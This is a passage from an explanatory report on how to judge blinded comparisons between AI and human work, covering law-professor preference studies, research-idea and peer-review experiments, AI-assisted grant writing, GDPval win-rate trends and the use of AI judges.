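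A professor could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. Unlike a forced choice, flagging means judging an answer against a fixed standard, so the low flag rate shows that the professors rarely thought the AI answers were bad, not just that they thought their colleagues' were worse. But 3.53% isn't an error rate, because flagging was optional and nobody separately checked every answer. A comparison took about 45 seconds in the researchers' trials, which leaves little time to check the law after reading two answers of around 90 words each.

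The Bradley–Terry analysis ranked Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, although Gemini's lead over that professor could be due to chance. The best professor led the worst by about 3.5 on the model's scale, much larger than the AI's lead of about 1.1 over the average professor. With a gap of 3.5, the model predicts that the best professor's answers would beat the worst's 97% of the time. Some of that gap is probably luck, since each professor wrote only about ten answers.

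A single scale also fits the two AI systems imperfectly. Their records against the professors were almost identical, so Gemini would be expected to win about 52% of its direct comparisons with NotebookLM, but it won nearly 60%. The professors may have noticed differences between two good answers that didn't matter when one answer was clearly weaker, so the order of the top three deserves less weight than the gap between the AI systems and the average professor.

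### Whether the professors shared a standard

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a common professional standard and not just private tastes. To test this, they took pairs of Gemini and human answers that several professors had judged and calculated how often two professors agreed. They compared this rate with a minimum of |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* is the share of judges who chose the AI's answer, and found that actual agreement was usually well above it.

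This test can't fail, because agreement calculated in this way can never fall below that minimum of 50%. If the professors were replaced with weighted coins that landed on the AI 75% of the time, two coins would both land on the AI in 56% of cases and both land on the human in 6%, so they would agree about 62% of the time. Random results would therefore pass as evidence of a shared professional standard.

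A better baseline is the agreement that independent votes would produce. At Gemini's win rate of 76%, that is

0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

Actual agreement was about 77% on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. The professors' agreement on policy questions therefore seems to reflect more than a general preference for the AI's answers, but there is little sign of this on doctrine and hypotheticals.

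Another analysis gives stronger evidence of a shared standard. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's if that colleague's answers had done well with the other judges. They broadly agreed about which colleagues wrote good answers, although their agreement could reflect shared taste as well as quality.

The ban on ties may have increased the AI's win rate. The researchers told the professors to follow even a slight preference, and assured them that choices between equally good answers would look nearly random in the combined data. That holds only if the slight preferences were split between the AI and human answers. If most professors slightly preferred the AI's phrasing, most near-ties would have counted as wins for the AI.

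### Whether style explains the result

To see whether the professors were responding to style, Salinas and colleagues measured seven surface features of each answer, including its length, reading ease and references to legal authorities. They used the differences between two answers to predict which one would win. Length was the only feature that clearly helped. An answer one standard deviation longer had nearly twice the odds of winning.

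The AI systems consistently won more often than this style model predicted. The test was fairly strict on the AI, because it would attribute to length any other merit that longer answers tend to have. But the seven features can't capture everything people mean by style. For example, a judge could like a confident opening or a smooth transition, neither of which would affect any of the features.

Matching the typical length also didn't fully remove the AI's advantage. A quarter of the professors' sample answers, which the researchers used to set the AI's length limits, had fewer than 50 words. The researchers told the AI systems not to write answers that short, so the systems avoided the lengths most likely to lose.

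*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on French-language chatbots, adjusts for style more directly. It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, which then estimates each chatbot's strength as if both answers had looked alike. This method would give the law study an estimated AI win rate at equal length, whereas the existing test shows only that style doesn't explain the whole lead. Either method could overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they include a necessary exception.

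### What three-minute answers leave open

The study supports the claim that contracts professors would rather give students a quick written answer from a 2025 AI model than one from a typical colleague. Unfamiliar questions seem to explain little of this preference, since professors marked only 14 of their 153 answers as covering a topic they didn't teach or as needing research, and leaving those out hardly changed the result.

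The comparison doesn't show which answer would be better if the professor had half an hour and the casebook. To match the AI, the average professor would have to improve by about a third of the gap between the worst and best professors in the study. Half an hour might be enough, but nobody has tested this. The AI systems also had room to improve, since the researchers used a simple prompt and default settings.

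Three minutes may be realistic for a question after class, but professors normally answer such questions aloud. They can ask what the student has misunderstood, watch the student's face and try another explanation. The written format removed these advantages. A follow-up study could vary the time limit and add transcripts of office-hours conversations.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Some British schools assess writing by comparative judgement. Teachers see two pieces of writing at a time and choose the better one, without giving marks. A statistical model combines their decisions into a scale.

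No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a recent assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils from 177 secondary schools. That many pieces make over two billion possible pairs, so the method depends on getting a reliable scale from a tiny fraction of them. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and AI judges made most of the rest. The AI judges agreed with 83% of the teachers' decisions, which the company says is similar to the usual agreement between teachers. Half of the disagreements were close calls, between pieces within 15 points of each other on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700.

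These figures come from the company that sells the service, and agreement alone doesn't show that either side is right. But the company's experience supports using comparisons. When it first asked AI models to give each piece a mark, they made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. They did much better when they only had to choose between two pieces.

Researchers could use the same method in a blinded insertion study by mixing the AI essays with the students' and having lecturers compare them in pairs. Human judges would be safer than AI judges, since the AI reviewers in the physics study gave AI plans much higher scores than the human reviewers did.

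To turn the resulting scale into grades, the researchers could add a few old essays on which examiners firmly agree, for example at 40, 50, 60 and 70 marks. An AI essay that lands between the 50 and the 60 has passed, regardless of how many student essays it beat. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with paintings, using those on which the experts' ratings agreed as fixed points and letting the comparisons determine the order. Two statistical methods then produced nearly identical scores, but their results differed considerably without the fixed points.

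### When a rubric serves better

A rubric lists the criteria for good work and the points each is worth. It is the better choice when experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain, or when one mistake outweighs all of an answer's merits. Suppose one medical reply is warm and clear but recommends ten times the right dose, while another is curt but correct. A physician choosing quickly between them might miss the error and pick the warm one. A rubric can include an instruction to check the dose and fail any reply that gets it wrong.

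Rubrics are also more practical for long work. A judge can hold two 90-word answers in mind at once, but not two hour-long consultations, which is one reason to use case checklists like those in Google's AMIE studies. A developer or student can also learn what to fix from a low rubric score for citing the wrong case, but not from a lost comparison.

The main weakness of a rubric is that it covers only what its author thought of. Reviewers using one may give no credit for an original argument, but a point for every expected fact in a long and dull essay. Salinas and colleagues preferred forced choices because good legal reasoning is hard to reduce to a list.

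Researchers can combine the formats if the judges have time. In the history study, the lecturers could first choose between the essays in each pair and then grade each essay against a short rubric covering factual errors and the pass standard. If the AI essays won 75% of the comparisons but led by only two marks, the lecturers had probably noticed a small difference consistently.

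## Checking whether the work reviewers prefer is really better

Ratings, rankings and forced choices all record an opinion that a judge formed by reading. Suppose an AI essay in the history study supports its main argument by quoting a July 1914 telegram that doesn't exist. A lecturer with twenty minutes per essay won't spend two days searching an archive for the telegram, so she gives the essay 74, and hiding the author's identity doesn't help her catch the error.

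Judges with limited time rely on signs of quality such as clear structure, confident wording and plenty of detail. These signs work fairly well for students' essays, because a student who takes care over the prose has usually taken care over the facts. An AI system writes polished prose whether or not the facts are right, so the signs are less reliable for its work. A lecturer who grades students well can therefore overrate AI essays even without any bias towards AI.

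Reading is an even weaker test of proposals. The reviewers in the physics study scored research plans for feasibility, but nobody carried them out. The contracts professors looked for mistakes when they flagged harmful answers, but even experts who look for mistakes can miss some.

### Three kinds of outcome check

Suppose a funder's reviewers prefer an AI's plan for a cheaper battery to a chemist's plan. An outcome check could test in three ways whether the AI's plan is really better.

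| Check | What the funder does | Time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify each claim | Looks up every cited paper and repeats the calculations | Days | Whether the battery would work |
| Carry out the plan | Has a laboratory build and test both batteries | Months | Whether anyone would want the battery |
| Follow the result | Sees whether manufacturers adopt either design | Years | How much luck and marketing contributed |

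Researchers should apply these checks to the human work too, and the checkers shouldn't know which work came from AI. For example, The AI Scientist's team found a flaw in the code behind its successful paper. This shows that reviewers can miss a serious fault in an AI paper, but not whether they miss more faults in AI papers than in human ones. If researchers can't check everything, they can check a random sample from each source.

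### Research ideas before anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared human and AI research ideas in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They paid 49 researchers $300 each to write up an idea on one of seven topics, with a $1,000 bonus for the top five. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. All proposals followed the same template, and an AI model rewrote them in the same style. In a small test, experts guessed the source of the rewritten proposals correctly half the time, as they would by chance.

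A group of 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews. They saw the human ideas, the AI ideas that the system itself ranked highest, and AI ideas that one of the study's authors picked from the system's output. The average scores out of 10 were:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, AI's choice | AI ideas, researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
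| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Novelty was the only measure on which both sets of AI ideas clearly beat the human ones in every analysis. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI system generated 4,000 candidates per topic and then chose among them. Its proposals were about 30% longer than the human ones, at 1,186 words against 902.

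The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly. When half of them picked the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with 56% of the placements, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure is 66% for complete papers at NeurIPS 2021. Si and colleagues concluded that even experts struggle to judge novelty, and proposed having researchers carry out the ideas.

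### The same ideas after three months of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 researchers. Each named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. Nineteen carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each produced working code and a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects.

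| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on every measure. The human ideas kept their scores except for the overall one, and finished ahead on all four measures. But those leads could be due to chance when each idea counts as one data point. Three of them look significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but the reviews aren't independent because four or five people reviewed each project. The study therefore shows that the AI's lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

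The evidence that the AI ideas' lead disappeared is stronger because it compares each idea's scores across the two reviews. A brilliant idea in one group would raise that group's scores in both reviews, and a stricter second set of reviewers would lower both groups' scores. For effectiveness, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas' by 0.05, a difference of 1.83 points.

Some of that loss may be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas first scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, although AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas first scored 4.83, below the human average of 5.10. If these differences came from lucky and unlucky first reviews, the gap would have narrowed by about 0.75 points under a new panel even if nobody had carried out the ideas. That would leave more than a point to attribute to the execution.

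Poor work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to be the reason. Reviewers scored the two groups almost identically on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. However, people spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, which may mean either that they put less effort into the AI ideas or that there was less in those ideas to pursue.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the proposed methods would work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve publication if its method worked. Afterward they could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or hadn't been compared with a strong alternative. The AI system had also proposed expensive studies. Reviewers liked its plan to have native speakers judge a method for adapting text to different cultures, but the researcher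 who ran the study used an AI judge instead to save money, and a later reviewer criticised that choice. Researchers dropped the human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but leaving those ideas out of the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

Within each group, most correlations between an idea's scores as a proposal and as a finished project were also weak. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting as proposals tended to excite them less as finished projects. So a blinded preference between proposals like these is weak evidence about which will lead to better research.

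The final scores are still opinions, though better informed, and they cover only ideas for new ways of prompting AI models. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and ScientistTwo's technical gains in 2026 suggest that a newer one might propose ideas that hold up better.

### Criticisms that specialists could check

The first kind of outcome check works well for peer reviews, because a review consists of separate claims that a specialist can compare with the paper. In Kim and colleagues' study of reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, the scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. To pass the composite test, a criticism had to be correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2, the best of the three AI models, scored 60.0% on this test, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

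The scientists judged 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms incorrect or unclear, compared with 7.7% of the top-rated human's. The rates for the other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, were 16.3% and 18.1%. GPT-5.2 still came out ahead of the top-rated human because the scientists judged 68% of its correct criticisms significant, compared with 53% of the human's.

Some of the AI's mistakes would have convinced a reader who didn't check. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the paper had corrected for it, and the scientist who checked could cite the equation and line numbers. In 37 comments, the scientists said AI reviewers had called something missing when the paper contained it. But in 28 comments, they praised AI reviewers for reading the submitted code, which one scientist admitted rarely having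 time to do.

This study was not blinded. The instructions explained that each AI criticism would have a main point, evaluation criteria and evidence, while each human criticism would be a single paragraph. The rating sheet also asked about "AI Reviewer 1", "2" and "3". The scientists therefore knew which criticisms came from AI, and their attitudes to AI could have raised or lowered the scores. Such attitudes probably affected the correctness ratings least, because a scientist can look up whether a paper contains an equation. Two scientists who rated the same criticisms agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%, and the AI's lead depends on significance.

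The AI reviewers also had different instructions. They could raise at most five points and had to leave out anything minor, while the human reviewers wrote for an editor and averaged nearly nine points, sometimes including typos. These limits can raise the share of the AI's points that pass, although Kim and colleagues regard them as a stricter standard for AI. If a human reviewer lists five important problems and five typos, only half of her points pass, even though pointing out the typos does the author no harm. In total, the top-rated humans received 544 ratings that passed the composite test, and GPT-5.2 received 259.

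The limit of five points may not have helped the AI much. When the researchers let a later model, GPT-5.4, raise up to 15 points, it raised about twice as many as it had under the limit, and the share that passed stayed near 95%. But an AI judge did that scoring, and the model was still told to skip minor issues. A fairer comparison would ask the human reviewers for their five most important points and put everyone's criticisms in the same format.

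When the scientists judged each review as a whole, GPT-5.2 no longer had a lead. It matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer in 48.6% of these judgments. This was still a high standard, because the scientists chose the top human after reading the reviews.

### When every item is good but they are all alike

Rating items one at a time can't show how much they repeat each other. Suppose a funder has ten proposals, and each has a 10% chance of producing a useful drug. If the proposals are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they are ten versions of one idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. A reviewer who reads one proposal would give it the same score in either case.

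The system in the first study by Si and colleagues had this problem. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated per topic were distinct, although the researchers had listed the titles of its earlier ideas in its instructions and told it not to repeat them. The reviewers couldn't have noticed, because the researchers removed the duplicates first and each reviewer saw at most seven ideas. People might also repeat themselves if they had to produce 4,000 ideas, but nobody tested that.

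AI reviewers also repeat each other. Kim and colleagues found an overlap rate of 21% between AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers, counting two criticisms as overlapping if they made the same complaint about the same part of a paper. An AI model classified the pairs, after its labels matched human labels on 93% of a test set.

The overlap greatly reduces the value of a second and third AI reviewer:

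| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Raised by only one and passed the composite test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The five-point limit explains why the AI panel raised fewer criticisms, but not why only 24% of them were unique, compared with 45% for the human panel. The table understates what the author gets from three AIs, because it leaves out good points that two or three of them shared. But one AI reviewer could replace a human without lowering the figure in the last column, whereas replacing all three humans reduced it by more than half. Rating each AI reviewer separately would not have revealed this difference.

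To detect sameness, researchers have to judge sets of work. In the history study, they could give a lecturer all five AI essays and ask how many different arguments they contain, then do the same with random groups of five student essays. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) takes a similar approach on a larger scale, comparing the spread of AI ideas with the spread of ideas in human papers.

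### AI reviews with a label

AAAI, a large annual AI conference, added AI reviews to its 2026 selection process. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. They contained no score or recommendation.

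Authors and reviewers could then rate reviews in a survey, which drew 5,834 responses. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

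Because everyone knew which reviews came from AI, these ratings mix opinions of the reviews with opinions of AI. In many of the experiments on label effects, an AI label lowered ratings, so the AI reviews may have been rated higher despite their label. But more than nine in ten of the conference's reviews, which numbered at least 69,000, got no response, and the people who did respond may have been unusually interested in AI.

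The respondents also differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. An author may resent a human reviewer who recommended rejection, whereas the AI reviews made no recommendation. Such resentment can't be the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough, and reviewers leaned the same way as authors, though less strongly.

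A survey can show whether people found a review useful, but not whether the errors it identified were real. Biswas and colleagues therefore also had an AI model plant a single flaw in each of 783 copies of papers from the previous year's conference, and counted how often the system's review pointed it out. The system caught 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a model that was simply asked for a review. It caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the flaws in how papers presented their significance. Because the planted flaws are known in advance, this kind of test hardly needs blinding. But no human reviewers took the test, and flaws that an AI model invents may be easier for another AI model to find.

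### AI help with grant proposals

Results are easiest to follow for years where institutions already keep records. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals to two US funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Two universities gave the researchers confidential access to about 5,700 proposals from 2021 to 2025, including unfunded ones, which are needed to test whether AI use improves the odds of funding. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) could not test this, because all 221,425 grant abstracts it examined, from US and British agencies, had won funding.

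Qian and colleagues measured AI involvement in a proposal as the estimated share of sentences in its abstract that AI had changed. To make the estimate, they had an AI model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and used the differences in vocabulary between the originals and the rewrites. They then compared proposals by the same scientist, so that lasting differences in talent or reputation between scientists wouldn't distort the result. The comparisons below are between proposals with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) and low involvement (the 25th).

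At the NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to be funded. Among funded NIH projects, those with high AI involvement produced about 5% more publications in the first year or two, but not clearly more papers among the 5% most cited in their field. At the NSF, AI involvement was not clearly associated with funding or publications.

At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement resembled recently funded work more closely. Among funded projects, those with high AI involvement ranked four or five places out of 100 lower for distinctiveness. Similar wording doesn't seem to be the cause, because having AI rewrite the 2021 abstracts hardly changed their distinctiveness. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026), Qian says AI may help an individual applicant while "collectively, there is a sort of convergence".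 A reviewer who scores one proposal at a time is unlikely to notice this convergence.

Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* presents the association as cause and effect in its headline. Qian and colleagues caution against this, because scientists choose when to use AI. Suppose a scientist writes equal numbers of safe and adventurous proposals, and the agency funds 24% of the safe ones and 16% of the adventurous ones, whether or not AI helped. If she uses AI heavily for three-quarters of the safe proposals and one-quarter of the adventurous ones, the success rates are:

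Heavy AI use: 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 16% = 22%

Light AI use: 0.25 × 24% + 0.75 × 16% = 18%

The four-point difference appears even though AI had no effect on any decision. The proposals with heavy AI use would also be less distinctive on average. Comparing each scientist only with herself doesn't solve this problem, because she chooses which proposals get AI help.

Even so, the study provides evidence that a blinded comparison can't. The reviewers were deciding on real grants, the applicants used AI however they liked, and the records show what the funded projects later published. But the study measures AI's help with writing, since no proposal was known to be the work of AI alone. A scientist who got an idea from AI but wrote the abstract herself would appear not to have used it. An agency could separate the effect of AI help from differences between applicants who choose to use AI and those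 who don't by offering help to a random half of its applicants and following both halves.

The publication results also can't show what rejected projects would have achieved. They cover only grants that began in 2023 and 2024, which is too recent to tell which projects will matter most. By the time that is known, the AI models that helped write the proposals will be long out of date.

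## Reading a trend from repeated studies

Blinded comparisons soon go out of date too, but comparing old and new ones shows how fast AI is improving only if the tasks and the human work are similar. Clinicians preferred the replies ChatGPT wrote in December 2022 to those of physicians on Reddit 78.6% of the time. In 2025, professionals rated the best model's work in *GDPval* as good as or better than an expert's 47.6% of the time. Read as a trend, these results would suggest that AI got worse, but the first study compared ChatGPT with unpaid volunteers writing short replies, while *GDPval* used tasks that take an experienced professional about seven hours.

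### Comparing results from different years

Two studies from different years usually differ in their tasks, judges, human comparison group and elicitation, and any of these can affect the result more than a year of progress in AI. In the literary imitation experiments, fine-tuning alone raised the AI's win rate among experts from 17% to 62%. If the first figure had come from a 2024 study and the second from a 2026 one, a reader could easily have attributed the increase to two years of better models.

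A chart of progress should date each result by the model tested, not by the paper, because a paper can appear months after the work it reports. In the physics study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 generated the AI plans between June and September 2025, but the results came out in July 2026. The study's AI reviewers were models from mid-2026, about a year newer than its AI writers. In the study by Salinas and colleagues, contracts professors judged the answers in August 2025, and the paper came out in May 2026.

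### Judges and human work change too

Repeating a study with the same instructions doesn't solve the problem, because the judges change. People who often write with AI are much better at spotting AI text, and more lecturers join that group every year. Suppose that lecturers in 2024 can't tell AI essays from students' essays. By 2027 they suspect 90% of the AI essays and 10% of the students', and take five marks off any essay they suspect. The AI essays then lose

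(0.9 − 0.1) × 5 = 4 marks

relative to the students'. If the AI had really improved by four marks, the study would show no progress. The bias could also shrink, since newer models may be harder to recognise. And judges' standards can rise for everyone, as they did among voters on Chatbot Arena.

New human work is changing as well. Suppose an AI's essays beat those of unaided students 70% of the time in 2023 and 80% in 2026. By 2026, however, half of the "student" essays come from an equally good AI, against which the win rate is 50%. The study would find

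0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

and report a decline of five points. Students who only use AI to improve their own drafts would also make the AI's lead look smaller, by an amount that is harder to calculate.

Reusing old human work avoids this but creates other problems. If the essays have been online, a newer model may have trained on them and could reproduce their best arguments. Old work can also become outdated. A physician's answer from 2023 may follow a guideline that has since changed, and a judge in 2027 would mark it down even though it was correct at the time.

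Researchers can test whether a model was trained on old tasks by keeping some of those tasks private. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. If a new model did much better on those 220 than on similar unpublished tasks, while older models did equally well on both, the new model probably benefited from training on the published ones.

### When the win rate approaches 100%

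A win rate can't rise above 100%, so equal improvements produce smaller and smaller gains. The Bradley–Terry scale shows this more clearly. If an item wins a share *p* of its comparisons, its lead in strength is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The step from 50% to 75% is exactly as large as the step from 75% to 90%, because each one triples the odds and so adds 1.10 to the lead.

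| Win rate | Odds | Lead in strength | Losses in 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 20 |
| 96.4% | 27 to 1 | 3.30 | 7 |
| 98.8% | 81 to 1 | 4.39 | 2 |

In the last two rows, a full step of progress changes only five verdicts out of 200, which could easily be chance. Careless judging also lowers the highest win rate a model can reach. If judges pick the wrong item in one comparison in 20, a model that is always better will win only 95% of the time, and the formula will underestimate its strength.

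Equal steps on the Bradley–Terry scale multiply the odds that particular judges prefer the work by the same factor. They don't measure equal changes in ability, so a lead of 2.20 doesn't mean twice the difference in ability that a lead of 1.10 does. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability.

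### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is the main example of a blinded comparison repeated across successive models. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Many tasks come with reference files, and the work produced includes documents, spreadsheets, slides and videos.

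Professionals ranked unlabelled work by AI and by others in their occupation on the 220 published tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

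OpenAI reported newer results in April 2026, in *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

| Model | Rate against professionals | Published | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | October 2025 | Professionals |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | October 2025 | Professionals |
| o3 | 35.2% | October 2025 | Professionals |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | October 2025 | Professionals |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | October 2025 | Professionals |
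| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | April 2026 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | April 2026 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 | Not stated |

OpenAI's models seem to have gone from losing most comparisons to winning or tying five in six, though the figures may count ties differently. The April figures count ties as wins. The 2025 figures for OpenAI's models come from a cost analysis that defines the rate as how often graders rated the AI's work better, which would exclude ties.

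The two Claude figures count ties the same way, as wins, and still rise by almost 33 points. Better elicitation could explain some of this rise. In the 2025 study, prompting GPT-5 to check its work, making a few software changes and choosing the best of four attempts together raised its win rate by about five points. OpenAI ran its models at a very high reasoning setting for the April results. A gain of five points might therefore not reflect a better model, but gains of more than 30 points probably do, unless the graders changed in a way that strongly favoured AI.

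The small differences at the top of the table mean much less. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. OpenAI's testers found GPT-5.5 Pro considerably better than GPT-5.4 Pro, but it scored only 0.3 points higher, and 2.6 points lower than the standard GPT-5.5. The rates may also be getting close to their ceiling. When other professionals re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings. If graders are similarly unreliable when the AI's work is better, even a much stronger model would lose a fair number of comparisons.

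A second measure, the rate of serious mistakes, would remain informative near that ceiling. Professionals rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing entries as unusable, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 lost six comparisons in ten, about 17% of all its work was unusable, including about 2% that was potentially catastrophic. A later model could win 85% of comparisons and still make as many catastrophic mistakes. Reporting these rates for each new model would show whether serious mistakes were becoming less frequent.

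GDPval's trend also applies only to tasks that someone has already specified in detail. When OpenAI's researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their usual length, leaving out hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse.

### From human graders to AI graders

Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of professional time. OpenAI therefore offers an AI grader for the published tasks, though it recommends human grading. The AI grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

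This small gap is less reassuring when the AI grader is used to measure a trend. The grader agreed with people most when judging weaker models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, and less when judging OpenAI's more capable models. A grader that works well on the first few models in a series may therefore do worse on later ones.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 without reporting a GDPval win rate. *GPT‑5.6* instead gives scores from GDPval-AA v2, a version by the testing company Artificial Analysis. These are Elo scores, which work like Bradley–Terry strengths but use different units, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. OpenAI's table lists only AI models, so it can't show how often any of them would beat a professional.

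Elo scores also can't be compared across versions. The table combines OpenAI's July scores with those from June 2026 on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*.

| Model | June leaderboard | Version 2, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,890 | 1,600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,769 | 1,494 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | 1,748 |

On version 2, GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by 254 points, which implies that it would win about 81% of their comparisons. Comparing Sol's July score with GPT-5.5's June score would wrongly suggest that Sol was slightly worse. The scores of both older models fell by almost 300 points between the two versions, while the gap between them hardly changed. We can measure this drop and Sol's lead only because version 2 included the older models.

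### An AI judge for the contracts answers

Salinas and colleagues used an AI judge to extend their study to newer models. The professors had preferred the AI's answers about 75% of the time, but had judged only Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. The researchers tested the AI judge, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, on comparisons the professors had already made, and found that it matched the majority of the professors about as well as the most typical professor did. They then had it rank nine more AI systems.

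The AI judge ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, ChatGPT 5.4 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the next group with the older ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the professors came last. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the gap between the strongest AI models and the professors has continued to widen.

The ranking only partly supports a steady upward trend. The newest Claude and ChatGPT models ranked above their predecessors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Google may have stopped adapting its models for education. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the April GDPval figures, so its low rank isn't surprising, but those figures don't include Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge could also have misranked two models of similar quality.

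Agreement with the professors is a weak test of whether an AI judge can rank strong AI models. In comparisons between an AI answer and a professor's, a judge that always chose the AI would agree with about 75% of the professors' votes without assessing quality. A better test is whether the judge ranks AI systems in the same order as the professors did. The results on that test are mixed. Both the professors and the AI judge preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to NotebookLM, but the professors did so only modestly, while the judge ranked NotebookLM "well below" Gemini.

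AI judges also struggle with some work that requires judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

One advantage of an AI judge for measuring a trend is that researchers can save a model with public weights, such as Llama-4 Maverick, and use exactly the same judge every year. But if that judge rates confident answers higher and each generation of models writes more confidently, its results will show progress every year, whether or not the answers are more accurate.

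Researchers could use an AI judge for most comparisons and have people judge a random sample of the same pairs in every round. Suppose the AI judge prefers a new model's answers to the professors' 88% of the time overall. In a random sample of 200 pairs, it prefers the model's answers 87% of the time, while professors judging the same pairs prefer them 78% of the time. The researchers should lower the overall estimate by about nine points, to 79%. If the gap between the AI and human judges grows from round to round, the researchers should stop relying on the AI judge's trend until they understand why.

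### Other measures of progress

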